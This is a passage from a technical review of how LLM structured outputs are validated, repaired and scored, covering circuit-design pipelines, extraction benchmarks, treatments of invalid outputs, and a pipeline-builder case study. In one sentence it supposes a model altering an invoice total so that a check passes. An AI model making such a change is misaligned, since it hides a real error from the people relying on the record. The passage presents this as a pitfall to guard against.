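| After the schema check | 17 (37.8%) | 35 (77.8%) | 30 (66.7%) |
| After labelling the ground | 18 (40.0%) | 35 (77.8%) | 30 (66.7%) |
| After repair | 38 (84.4%) | 41 (91.1%) | 32 (71.1%) |

The repair loop, which worked from the structural check's messages, raised the structural pass rate by 44 points but the share of circuits with the right components by only 4. After repair, at least 6 of the 38 circuits that passed the structural check had the wrong components. Someone who saw only the structural pass rate would greatly overestimate how much the designs had improved.

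The stored versions also show that repair can do damage. Repair fixed 20 circuits structurally and broke none. In the simulator, seven circuits that had failed before repair now ran, and one that had run now failed. That one was a temperature sensor design that had originally run despite a loose node. The model connected the loose node with a resistor, and the new circuit passed the structural check but short-circuited the sensor. The failure showed up in ngspice, but a pipeline with only the structural check would have accepted the circuit.

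### The same pipeline with a stronger model

Hedayati Pirouzan also ran all 150 requests through the pipeline with a stronger model, muse-spark-1.2-contributor. Other researchers cannot reproduce this run, so the paper includes it only as a contrast.

| | GPT-4o mini | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits sent for repair | 67 | 3 |
| Model calls per circuit | 1.62 | 1.02 |
| Schema-valid | 98.0% | 100% |
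| Passed the structural check | 82.7% | 100% |
| Ran in ngspice | 88.7% | 99.3% |
| Right components | 74.0% | 95.3% |

The repair loop made 44 of GPT-4o mini's circuits structurally valid, so without it that model would lose many usable designs. The stronger model would lose at most three. Even with repair, one circuit still passed the structural check under both models but failed in the simulator with the same error message.

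The simulation test was itself faulty at first. It gave the share of working circuits as 94.0%, about five points too low, mainly because it looked for a steady state in every circuit. Oscillators never reach one, so the test rejected designs that the deployed pipeline simulated correctly.

With the stronger model, all 150 circuits passed both the schema check and the structural check, but seven lacked the components the task specified.

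## Benchmarks that score the values inside valid records

Benchmarks give many models the same documents and compare the returned values with verified answers, called references. They cover more models and documents than the experiments described so far, but their scores depend heavily on what counts as a match.

### Scoring a record path by path

The scoring program flattens the record into paths, each leading to a single value. For example, `line_items.0.amount` leads to the amount on the first line of an invoice, because the numbering starts at zero. Value accuracy is the share of the reference's paths where the model's output has the same value as the reference.

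Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, give the example of a question about whether two film directors have the same nationality. The source text describes Hal Ashby as American and Ciro Ippolito as Italian. Suppose one answer says "United States" instead of "American", and a second answer also lists the directors in the opposite order:

| Path | Reference | First answer | Second answer |
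|---|---|---|---|
| `directors.0.name` | Hal Ashby | Hal Ashby | Ciro Ippolito |
| `directors.0.nationality` | American | United States | Italian |
| `directors.1.name` | Ciro Ippolito | Ciro Ippolito | Hal Ashby |
| `directors.1.nationality` | Italian | Italian | United States |
| `are_same_nationality` | false | false | false |
| Value accuracy | | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Both answers are schema-valid, and most people would accept either. Singh and colleagues defend the rule about order for lists such as receipt lines and speaker turns, but acknowledge it is too strict for lists with no natural order. This example omits the free-text reasoning field that the published schema requires. A model can match such a field only by using exactly the same words as the reference.

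### The Structured Output Benchmark

Singh and colleagues published this benchmark in April 2026 with results for 21 models. The models received all three of its sources as text. The "image" records are transcripts of PDF pages, and the "audio" records are transcripts of meetings. The researchers wanted to test extraction without also testing image or speech recognition.

| | Text | Images | Audio |
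|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 5,000 | 209 | 115 |
| Average length of the source, in tokens | 919 | 527 | 7,373 |
| Schema-valid, median model | 97.5% | 88.0% | 91% |
| Value accuracy, median model | 79.8% | 52.6% | 18.9% |
| Value accuracy, best model | 83.0% | 67.2% | 23.7% |
| Records entirely right, best model | 52.6% | 13.0% | 0.9% or less |

GLM-4.7 came first on text, Gemma 4 31B on images and Gemini 2.5 Flash on audio. The authors work for JigsawStack, whose model Interfaze-Beta came sixth overall.

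The audio scores are low because the meeting transcripts are eight times as long as the text sources and nearly all of their schemas are in the benchmark's hardest class. Sound wasn't a factor, since people wrote the transcripts. A real pipeline would probably do worse, because speech recognition would add mistakes.

Singh and colleagues sort the failures into five types:

- Parse failures: the output is not valid JSON. On text, six models had none, but 13.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs failed this way.
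- Schema violations: the JSON is valid but lacks a required field or has the wrong nesting.
- Value errors: the structure is right but the content is wrong. In one meeting, the product's target age was "15 to 35 years", and a model wrote "25 to 35".
- Missing paths: the output leaves out values that the reference contains.
- Type mismatches: the value is right but has the wrong type, such as the text "42" instead of the number.

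A schema check catches the first two kinds of error and most type mismatches. It does not catch value errors, or a missing path when the schema does not require that field or list item.

### The zero rule

If an output does not parse or breaks the schema, the benchmark sets all its value scores to zero. This makes sense for a company whose software cannot load such a record, but it gives an output with every value correct and a stray comma the same score as one with every value invented.

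Dividing value accuracy by the share of schema-valid outputs removes these zeros and gives the value accuracy among valid records:

| Model and source | Schema-valid | Value accuracy | Value accuracy among valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, text | 97.2% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 99.9% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, text | 85.8% | 69.3% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, images | 99.5% | 67.2% | 67.5% |
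| Gemini 2.5 Flash, images | 78.6% | 55.9% | 71.1% |

On text, GPT-OSS-20B is 13.7 points behind the leader in the published ranking but only 4.6 points behind when only valid records are counted. On images, the same change puts Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead of Gemma. These comparisons are not quite fair either, because each model has a different set of valid records, and the inputs for which it produced invalid records may have been the hardest.

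The paper reports that 17% to 31% of values on text are wrong despite valid structure. The 31% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B and includes its invalid outputs, which were scored as zero. Among valid records alone, 15% to 24% of values are wrong across the 21 models.

Even that range is too high, because a second rule can set a valid record's score to zero. For text, this happens when the output's paths overlap with the reference's by less than 95%. Without its delivery line, the Dublin invoice has eight of the ten paths and seven correct values, so its value accuracy would be 70%. But the overlap is 2 × 8 / (8 + 10) = 89%, so the record scores zero. For images and audio, the rule lowers the score gradually instead.

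The zero rule also affects the benchmark's test of constrained decoding. When the provider enforced the schema on the audio records, Gemini 2.5 Flash's value accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. Most of that gain came from fewer invalid outputs scoring zero, since the share of valid outputs rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, while value accuracy among valid records rose only from 27.6% to 28.2%.

*From Pixels to Structure* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure by reporting two scores. One is zero if the JSON is invalid, while the other still gives partial credit for how closely the raw text resembles the reference.

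### How much of the gap is model error

Exact matching accounts for some of the gap between validity and value accuracy. Singh and colleagues list harmless mismatches, such as "First of December" for "December 1st", but do not count them. They also report a more lenient score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both values. The leading models scored 88.4% on text, 83.7% on images and 46.4% on audio by this measure. The audio score was almost double the value accuracy.

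The softer score cannot separate real errors from harmless variants, however. Here is the formula applied to three mismatches:

| Reference | Output | Word overlap | Real error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | 57% | Yes |
| December 1st | First of December | 40% | No |
| American | United States | 0% | No |

The wrong age range gets the highest score of the three, so the true share of acceptable values could be above or below the softer score.

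The references also contain mistakes. Singh and colleagues estimate from five samples of 100 text records that about 3% still had an error after review. Even if a model scored zero on every such record, this would explain only three points of GPT-5.4's 17-point gap on text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote first drafts of the text references, which people then accepted or edited. Because the benchmark rewards exact wording, this may have favored Gemini models.

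The researchers also switched off reasoning wherever they could, arguing that extraction mostly involves finding information already in the source. But the text questions require combining facts from several passages, and in the previous section's experiments, models often answered more accurately when they could reason first. The scores may therefore understate the accuracy of a pipeline that allows reasoning.

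Some errors may come from the schema itself. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) describes two extraction projects in which human reviewers traced some problems to how fields were defined or interpreted. It advises checking the accuracy of each field separately, because a single overall figure can be misleading.

The benchmark is good evidence that valid records often contain wrong values, since the age range and several other published examples are clear errors. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

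### What other benchmarks count as a pass

Four other benchmarks use different rules. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 35 PDF documents, such as loan agreements and financial filings. An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), used 370 business documents. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) used 995 short messages, such as requests for IT support. *OMNISTRUCT* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapted 15 existing datasets, each with its own measure.

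The last column of this table applies each rule to the second answer about the two directors, which had "United States" and the reversed list:

| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Score for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structured Output Benchmark | A value identical to the reference at the same path | 20% |
| ExtractBench (Ferguson) | A field that meets its own rule, such as an exact match or the same meaning | Up to 100% |
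| ExtractBench (Zhang) | A value that matches the reference or a listed alternative, in any list order | 80%, or 100% if "United States" is a listed alternative |
| LLMStructBench, whole records | A record with no errors at all | 0% |

The same output can therefore score anything from 0% to 100%, so the headline figures from these benchmarks are not comparable.

Ferguson and colleagues report that models got only 4.6% of fields right, mostly because every field in an invalid output counted as wrong. Only 107 of 210 attempts produced a valid record. Seven financial filings with a 369-field schema made up 84% of all fields, and no model produced a valid record for any of them. Some failures had little to do with reading ability. Stray commas invalidated 31 outputs, and Anthropic's 100-page limit for PDFs blocked all ten loan agreements for both Claude models, which caused another 20 failures.

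The paper reports 72.9% accuracy for valid records alone, but only 844 (45%) of the 1,874 schema fields in those 107 records passed. The 72.9% must therefore be based on a smaller set of fields. Pass rates also varied by document type, with 84% of fields passing in valid loan agreements but only 14% in valid sports results. The sports figure is low partly because a few mistakes in a nested list of athletes could make the whole list fail.

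The providers' structured-output modes reduced the number of valid records from 107 to 77, mainly because every provider rejected the résumé schema. The effect on content was mixed. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on loan agreements but rose from 0% to 32.3% on research papers.

Tenckhoff and colleagues scored the same outputs in two ways. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.96 on a measure that gives partial credit for each field, but only about 52% of their records were entirely right. Even a small error rate per field can leave many records with at least one error. If each of the ten values in the Dublin invoice had an independent 94% chance of being right, only 54% of such invoices would be free of errors.

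The partial-credit score can also hide failed outputs, apparently because it leaves out those that could not be parsed. Phi-3 3.8B scored 0.95 on it but only 0.01 on the whole-record measure, which also penalises failures.

Tenckhoff and colleagues also compared giving the schema only in the prompt with enforcing it during generation as well. These are the totals across all models:

| | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
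|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Records entirely right | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement almost eliminated complete failures but did not increase the number of correct records. Some of the additional wrong values come from outputs that had failed without enforcement and so had no values to score. That cannot explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 14B, which had only one complete failure without enforcement. Enforcement turned correct records into silent errors for this model, and its number of correct records fell from 433 to 364.

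OmniStruct shows most clearly that models can follow a schema and still get the content wrong. Fewer than 0.5% of outputs had a parsing error or lacked a required field, so invalid outputs had almost no effect on the scores. Yet GPT-4o's scores ranged from 10.8% on finding relations in scientific texts to 95.2% on school mathematics. Some low scores may reflect unfamiliarity with a dataset's labelling conventions, since the models saw no worked examples.

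### Results for newer models

There is little sign that the gap has narrowed. The Structured Output Benchmark allows the most direct comparison, because its authors have added newer models under the same rules. The table combines all three sources, and the last three rows come from Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*:

| Model | Schema-valid | Value accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
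| GLM-4.7 (best value accuracy in April) | 96.5% | 80.4% | 16.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 82.0% | 14.6 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 97.5% | 80.6% | 16.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.3% | 78.7% | 20.6 points |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest gap, but it may have had an advantage. According to Interfaze's *structured output benchmark* page, the model's reasoning cannot be switched off completely.

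Scores on business documents can be much higher. In June and July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested two agents that can write programs and check their own work. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Codex returned a record for all 370 documents, but Claude Code returned only 336, and each missing record counted as zero. Claude Code averaged 95.9% on the documents it completed, although these may have been easier than the ones it missed. On 17 invoices, receipts and similar documents, Codex scored 98.2% and Claude Code 99.2%.

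These figures need some caution because the researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first with 95.6%. Also, for many of the real documents, they accepted a value as the reference when several extraction systems agreed on it, so a mistake shared by all the systems would count as correct.

Long documents cause models to leave out values, an error that a schema rarely catches. On documents of more than 50 pages, 83.7% of the values that Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were right, but it found only 26.5% of the values it should have, mostly because it missed list entries.

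In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), only 49.0% of the values that Claude Sonnet 5 gave for a set of receipts were correct. The model received text extracted from the receipts instead of the images, and that text may have lacked layout information. *ExtractBench Pro* (November 2026), a harder test, starts from the observation that even the most powerful models still do poorly on many real documents.

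There is less evidence on the newest models. Fronset's *Schema Filling and Fact Extraction Need Different Models and Checks* gives scores from 28 November 2026, on a scale that appears to go up to 10. On producing structured output, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.78 and the median of 28 models was 9.24. On extracting individual facts from a text, the best model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 7.69 and the median was 6.93.

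This fits the older pattern of good form and weaker content, but it does not measure the gap between them, because the two scores come from different tasks and neither is the share of values that match a verified answer. Fronset also sells a service that chooses models based on these rankings.

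## How published evaluations count outputs that fail validation

Before researchers can score a model's answer, a parser has to find it in the output. The parser is a validator, since it rejects outputs it can't read. Researchers can drop the rejected outputs, count them as wrong, repair them or ask the model again, and the choice changes the model's score.

### One test, four scores

Suppose a model processes 1,000 items and the parser rejects 100 of the outputs. Of the 900 valid outputs, 720 are correct and 180 are wrong.

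| What happens to the 100 invalid outputs | Calculation | Accuracy | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers drop them | 720 / 900 | 80% | If an output is valid, how likely is it to be correct? |
| They count as wrong | 720 / 1,000 | 72% | How often does a single call produce a correct output that a program can use? |
| Researchers query the model again and get 60 more correct answers | 780 / 1,000 | 78% | How often does the model produce such an output when it may retry? |
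| Their content is unknown | 720 / 1,000 to 820 / 1,000 | 72% to 82% | How often did the model have the right answer, whatever its format? |

A company that sends every invalid record to a person needs the first figure, which corresponds to a delivered error rate of 20%. The second figure, which corresponds to a model error rate of 28%, suits a program that makes one call and has no fallback. The third describes the model together with its retries, which here required at least 100 extra calls.

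How researchers count invalid outputs can also reverse a ranking. A second model that writes only valid outputs and gets 760 of 1,000 right scores 76% under every method. It ranks below the first model when researchers drop invalid outputs and above it when they count them as wrong.

### Retrying, then dropping what still fails

Researchers can combine these treatments by repeating the failed queries and then dropping any outputs that are still invalid. If the 100 repeated queries produce 60 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 invalid outputs, accuracy is 780 / 990, or 78.8%.

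*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this combination. It tested ten models on 626 risk-of-bias assessments, in which a reviewer judges whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. Each assessment has 22 questions, and fixed rules turn the answers into a risk level for each of five areas and then an overall level. The strictest score is the share of assessments in which a model's answers follow these rules at every step.

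The parser required valid JSON with only the six permitted answer codes. If an output failed, the software tried again, and the scores cover only the assessments it could eventually parse. The number of parsed assessments ranged from 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 626 for three other models. The last two columns below show the scores over all 626 assessments if every missing one had failed or if every missing one had succeeded.

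| Model | Readable assessments | Published score | Missing ones all fail | Missing ones all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 554 | 45.1% | 39.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 38.4% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 618 | 29.9% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 626 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Baichuan M3 | 570 | 11.6% | 10.5% | 19.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first whether or not the missing assessments count as failures, but counting them as failures shrinks its lead over Gemini 3 Flash from 6.7 points to 1.6. Baichuan M3 could rank above or below DeepSeek.

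Huang and colleagues excluded malformed outputs to show that some models scored very low because of poor reasoning, not formatting. The results for Llama 3.3 70B support this well, since all 626 of its assessments were readable and none followed the rules throughout. But the published counts were taken after retries, so they do not show how often each model failed on the first attempt.

### Repairing, then dropping what still fails

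Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 decisions in cancer care, such as which treatment to choose or which test result to ask for first. Their scoring program corrects known, easily fixed deviations in invalid outputs before it judges the content. For example, it accepts `need` for the field `needs` and `rational` for `rationale`.

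Outputs that are still invalid after this get one of two technical labels, one for text that is not JSON and one for JSON that breaks the schema. Zhang and colleagues exclude these outputs from the accuracy figures but track them as a measure of each model's robustness.

The separate count matters because accuracy alone can miss the effect of a repair. In the 1,000-item example, suppose repair rules recover 50 of the 100 invalid outputs, and 40 of those 50 are correct. If researchers drop the other 50 invalid outputs, accuracy is 760 / 950, or still 80%. Only the count of technical failures, which falls from 100 to 50, shows that the repair helped.

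For eight of the nine models, truncation made fewer than 1% of outputs unreadable, so dropping those outputs can change a score by less than one point. The study's main finding is that for 42.1% of the decisions, no model answered correctly. That percentage is based on all 2,005 decisions, so a technical failure counts as a failure to answer correctly.

A score computed after repair measures the model and the repair rules together. If a hospital's software looks for `needs` and has no such rules, it will find nothing in a record that contains `need`.

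Repair can also hide a fault in the test itself. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) describes models that list the medical terms in a text. With a limit of 900 tokens, the software repaired 2,233 of 11,691 outputs (19%) because they had been cut off. A repaired list is valid, but it lacks any terms the model would have written after the cut. With higher limits, the software repaired 92 outputs. Nine outputs were unreadable in both cases, so readers who saw only that count could not tell that the first limit was too low.

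The study scores unreadable outputs as empty lists. This lowers the share of real terms that the model finds, but not the share of its listed terms that are right, because an empty list contains no false terms.

### Counting unreadable answers as errors

Like the Structured Output Benchmark with its zero rule, Larson and Leach (2026) score strictly in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, but they then check how much strict scoring matters. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test whether programs can sort documents into 16 types, such as invoices and memos. Larson and Leach gave four language models the text of 38,377 pages, with three different prompts, and counted any answer that did not name one of the 16 types as an error.

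They call this the conservative choice but point out that it mixes skill at classification with skill at following instructions. The four models differed greatly in how well they followed instructions. For gpt-oss-20b, only 9 pages had an unreadable answer to at least one prompt, compared with 2,771 pages (7.2%) for Mistral 7B.

Repeating the analysis without the affected pages raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points with every prompt, from an original range of 54.6% to 57.0%. None of the twelve comparisons between prompts changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. The scoring rule thus affected Mistral's estimated accuracy, but not the conclusion about which prompt suits it best.

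In another test, Larson and Leach used 2,909 pages that belonged to none of the 16 types and added "none of the above" to the list of answers. Mistral often returned a label that wasn't on the list, such as `legal_document`. These invented labels counted as correct because they placed the page outside the 16 types. A schema with a fixed list of values would have rejected them, removing 53% to 64% of Mistral's successes.

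Strict scoring can also make a model appear to improve when it has not. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) studies how models behave when their prompts or answers are compressed, and counts any answer the parser cannot find as wrong. On one set of science questions, the parser could read 49% of Gemma-4-E4B's baseline answers but 88% of its answers at the first level of compression. The model's measured accuracy could therefore rise just because the parser works better on short outputs. *CAVEWOMAN* does not report such gains where the parser could read fewer than 95% of the baseline answers, which was the case in 45 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

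### Counting only the errors a parser can confirm

By contrast, *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps unreadable answers in the total but does not count them as errors. The study asked 21 models whether each of 3,323 social norms applies everywhere, like the ban on torture, or belongs to a particular culture, like the rule against sticking chopsticks upright in rice.

This makes sense for an error rate. In the 1,000-item example it gives 180 / 1,000, or 18%, which is how often a user would receive a wrong answer that looks usable. But Liang and colleagues also calculate accuracy as one minus the combined error rate. That gives 82% in the example, the top of the possible range, because it treats all 100 invalid outputs as correct. A model that never gave a readable answer would score 100%. A published accuracy can be too high by at most the model's share of unreadable answers,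 so the problem is small for a model that nearly always follows the format.

A similar effect appears in another of their tests, which measured how often models responded harmfully to a false statement about a norm, for instance by accepting it as true. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of harmful responses, 25.4%, but it avoided giving a judgement in 19.8% of cases, while no other model did so in more than 0.9%. Liang and colleagues therefore excluded Haiku when marking the best results. When Haiku took a position, 31.7% of its responses were harmful, compared with 29.0% for o3-mini. Haiku ranked 18th of 21 models by share of appropriate responses.

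### When dropping outputs is harmless

Dropping invalid outputs gives a fair estimate of accuracy on all items only if failure to parse is unrelated to difficulty, so that the valid outputs resemble a random sample of the whole. In the 1,000-item example, the model would then have got about 80 of the 100 dropped items right, and its accuracy would be 80% with or without them.

Now suppose that half of the items are easy and half are hard, and that all 100 invalid outputs come from hard items:

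| | Items | Valid outputs | Correct | Accuracy among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 500 | 460 | 92% |
| Hard | 500 | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 720 | 80% |

If the model would have got 65% of the missing hard items right too, its true accuracy is 78.5% (785 of 1,000). If the missing items are the hardest and it would have got only 30% right, its true accuracy is 75%. Dropping the missing items gives 80% in both cases.

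Failures often cluster on hard questions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parser based on text patterns failed to find an answer in 0.1% of Apertus 70B's outputs for ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, but in 21.2% of its outputs for the much harder GPQA. For OLMo-3 7B, the rates were 0.4% and 22.3%. Harder questions may lead to longer answers, which are more difficult to parse, but whatever the cause, dropping the failures would remove mostly hard questions.

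*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) drops the 1.3% of responses its parser could not read. A manual check found contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition of a character. The paper calls these genuine model faults and gives that as a reason to exclude them, but it is a better reason to count them as wrong, since they give the user no usable answer. At 1.3%, though, the choice hardly affects the results.

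When researchers compare several models, validation failures may remove different items for each model. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) avoids this by discarding a software package if any of its models gave an invalid response. All the models are then compared on the same packages, but the models with the most invalid responses have the most influence on which packages remain. The model phi gave 72 invalid responses to about 65,000 packages, while gpt4all gave 1,137. The paper notes that a better parser or a second query could have saved some of the discarded packages.

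### How far missing answers could change a result

If researchers cannot tell what the rejected outputs contain, they can still calculate the most extreme results those outputs could produce. For a single accuracy figure, the calculation is simple:

```
lowest accuracy  = correct / all items
highest accuracy = (correct + invalid) / all items
```

The width of this range equals the share of invalid outputs, which is 10 percentage points in the 1,000-item example. When researchers compare two conditions, missing answers in both widen the range.

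*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tests whether a model that has just given mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers in a conversation judges the next item differently. Twelve models judged code, online comments and meals, with and without such a history. The parser found no clear yes or no in 5,965 of the 84,088 responses (7.09%).

The parser could not read 28.4% of the responses from Qwen3 30B and 22.3% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.05% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also failed more often when there was no history (9.71%) than when there was (6.29% to 7.38%), which is the comparison the study depends on. The two models with the highest failure rates often began their responses with phrases such as "This depends on". Models probably hedge most on borderline items, and Temkit found the largest effects on items where a model was uncertain, so the dropped responses may have been especially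 informative.

Each item was repeated up to ten times per condition. Here is a made-up example of one item:

| | "No" | "Yes" | Unreadable | Share of "no" if dropped | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without history | 5 | 4 | 1 | 56% | 50% | 60% |
| With history | 4 | 5 | 1 | 44% | 40% | 50% |

If we drop the unreadable answers, the history lowers the share of "no" by 11 points. The drop is largest, from 60% to 40%, if we count the unreadable answer given without the history as "no" and the one given with it as "yes". If we count them the other way round, the share stays at 50%. The true effect is therefore a drop of between 0 and 20 points.

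Temkit did this for the whole dataset. The average effect was −0.17 standard deviations with unreadable responses dropped, and −0.025 and −0.32 at the two extremes. The effect stays negative even in the worst case, but its size could be anything from almost zero to nearly double the published figure. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, because every unreadable response would have to push the result the same way. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 did not change the −0.17, but that only tests whether this one model was responsible.

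The bounds also assume that the parser correctly classified the answers it accepted. An earlier version of Temkit's parser had more and broader patterns for "no" than for "yes", and it checked for "no" first, so it classified many hedged answers as "no". The corrected parser changed 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes" in a dataset of 75,898 responses, and the measured effect grew from −0.14 to −0.17. The share of unreadable responses fell only from 8.32% to 7.85%, so a researcher who monitored only that share would have missed the problem.

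### Strict or lenient scoring

The case for strict scoring is that a deployed system must handle every output its software cannot read. A benchmark that drops these outputs makes the model look more reliable than users will find it, especially if the failures occur on the hardest items.

However, a strict score partly measures how well a model follows one particular format. In Verma's experiment, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts would have scored zero because of code fences alone. Someone who wants to know how well a model understands documents, or who plans to use a different format, would learn little from that score.

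The right way to count invalid outputs depends on the use. A company choosing a model for its accounts should count them as failures, provided the test uses the company's own schema and clean-up rules. For a scientific claim about the knowledge a model contains, lenient scoring is more suitable, together with bounds that show how much the invalid outputs could change the result.

Researchers can also test models both with and without restricting their output to valid answers. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), which examines how models assign labels to texts, records any answer that matches no available label as invalid and reports how often this happens. It compares these results with a run in which the models could generate only valid labels. The restricted run removes the formatting failures without dropping any items, but blocking tokens can change which answer a model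 gives.

The simplest remedy is to publish how many of each model's outputs were correct, valid but wrong, and invalid. With counts of 720, 180 and 100, a reader can calculate the 80% accuracy among valid outputs, the 72% accuracy among all outputs, and the range from 72% to 82%, which depends on how many invalid outputs contained correct answers. Calculating the 78% accuracy after retries also requires the same three counts from after the retries.

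## Case reports from working pipelines

Companies sometimes publish what they found when they examined their own validators and repair loops. One such report is enough to prove that a failure happens in practice, and it often gives more detail about the cause than a benchmark can. It cannot show how common the failure is, because companies choose which incidents to publish and seldom say how many records they checked. The writers usually built the system they describe, and sometimes the test as well.

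### A validator that was wrong in both directions

The software company Digibee sells a platform that connects business systems through pipelines, which are JSON documents in Digibee's own language. A pipeline often has dozens of steps, such as a database query or a file transfer. Language models write these documents from a description of what the customer needs. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) compares an older and a newer program that do this.

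The older builder has one model write the whole pipeline and revise it until the platform's validator accepts it. The builder runs a test only after that. The newer builder asks a strong model for an outline and has a small model fill in each step separately. When the validator reports an error, only the step that caused it goes back to the model.

The validator rejected correct pipelines for several recurring reasons:

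- It did not recognise references to some values stored on the platform, such as `{{ global.name }}`.
- It mistook the name of a field for a call to a function.
- It evaluated expressions with empty placeholders, so conversions failed that would have worked on real data.
- Its grammar did not allow a legitimate way of referring to the current item in a loop.

Schema validation also accepted pipelines that could not run. In one, a numeric error code was written as a decimal. The execution engine rejected it only when a run reached the step containing it, so a test that took another path would have missed the fault.

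During development, Chaves and colleagues found that acting on every validator message damaged correct steps. If a step is already correct, the model can satisfy the message only by changing something that should stay as it is. They give no figures for this damage, but *SecReason* (2026) tested the same effect on code, using fifteen programming tasks with no security flaw and security rules that were deliberately too broad. One rule flagged any use of a hashing library, even though the task required hashing. Repairing the code in response to these false warnings broke working programs and used more tokens.

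### Sorting messages before repairing anything

Digibee's newer builder therefore sorts the validator's messages before it repairs anything. This triage has four classes:

| Class | Meaning | What the builder does |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The validator or a service behind it failed | Calls the validator again |
| False positive | The pipeline is valid and the message is wrong | Leaves the step alone |
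| Provisioning | The test environment lacks something, such as a connector | Does not count it as an error |
| Genuine | Everything else | Sends the step back to the model, for at most five rounds |

The builder recognises false positives mainly by the wording of the validator's message. But a misspelt variable name might well produce the same message as a correct name that the validator does not know, so the builder also runs each pipeline in the real engine, with simulated external services. It records the data at chosen points, because a run can finish without an error and still deliver nothing.

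A second rule limits the damage from repairs. The builder applies each change to a copy of the last accepted pipeline and compares the two versions on four measures: genuine validation errors, structural defects, faulty references to data, and the test result. It keeps the change only if no measure gets worse and no new error appears in a step that the change modified or that previously had no errors. For example, it rejects a repair that fixes the third step but breaks the seventh.

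*From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) uses a similar rule for changes meant to make web pages more accessible. Its loop rejected all 126 deliberately harmful changes that the researchers fed it. But the rule protects only what the checks measure. If the model lowers the Dublin invoice's total to match an incomplete list of lines, the number of errors falls from one to zero and the loop keeps the change.

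### Three results from the same builds

In late October 2026, Chaves and colleagues ran both builders on 35 cases from customer projects, several times each. A build passed if the pipeline was valid and the engine ran it without an exception. The newer builder's lead depended on who decided what was valid:

| How validity was decided | Newer builder's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
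| Each builder's own report | 17.6 points | 4.5 to 31.4 |
| The same triage for both builders | 11.9 points | 1.0 to 24.0 |
| The validator's raw verdicts | 4.3 points | −8.6 to 17.9 |

The last interval includes zero, so with raw verdicts the builders might be equally good. The whole 11.9-point lead came from one set of 21 cases. On that set, triage raised the newer builder's pass rate from 81.0% to 98.4%, but the older builder's only from 73.8% to 78.6%. The newer builder left false messages in place, while the older one kept rewriting until the validator returned no more messages or no attempts were left. The two builders had different false-rejection rates (*f* in the equation for the rejection rate), so their raw rejection rates were not comparable.

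A builder therefore scores worse on raw verdicts for leaving correct steps alone. But the triage is also open to suspicion, because the researchers wrote it themselves. They based the classes on messages they saw while developing the newer builder, and added two after reviewing the older builder's remaining errors. They chose the 11.9-point comparison only after the October runs, and nobody outside the team reviewed the classes. Their team also maintains the validator. However, all three researchers had worked on the older builder too, so they had no obvious reason to configure it badly.

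The best evidence for the triage comes from a second campaign in mid-November. Of the 22 pipelines that counted as valid only because of the triage, 21 ran in the engine.

### The November results

The second campaign included 32 new cases that the team had not used to develop either builder. On these, the choice of validator verdict and test could put either builder ahead:

| How the builds were judged | Newer builder's lead | 95% confidence interval |
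|---|---|---|
| The same triage, each builder's own test | −1.6 points | −4.7 to 0.0 |
| Raw validator verdicts | −9.4 points | −18.8 to −1.6 |
| The newer builder's test for both | +10.9 points | 2.3 to 20.3 |
| The same, ignoring failures caused by thin test data | +4.7 points | −0.8 to 11.7 |

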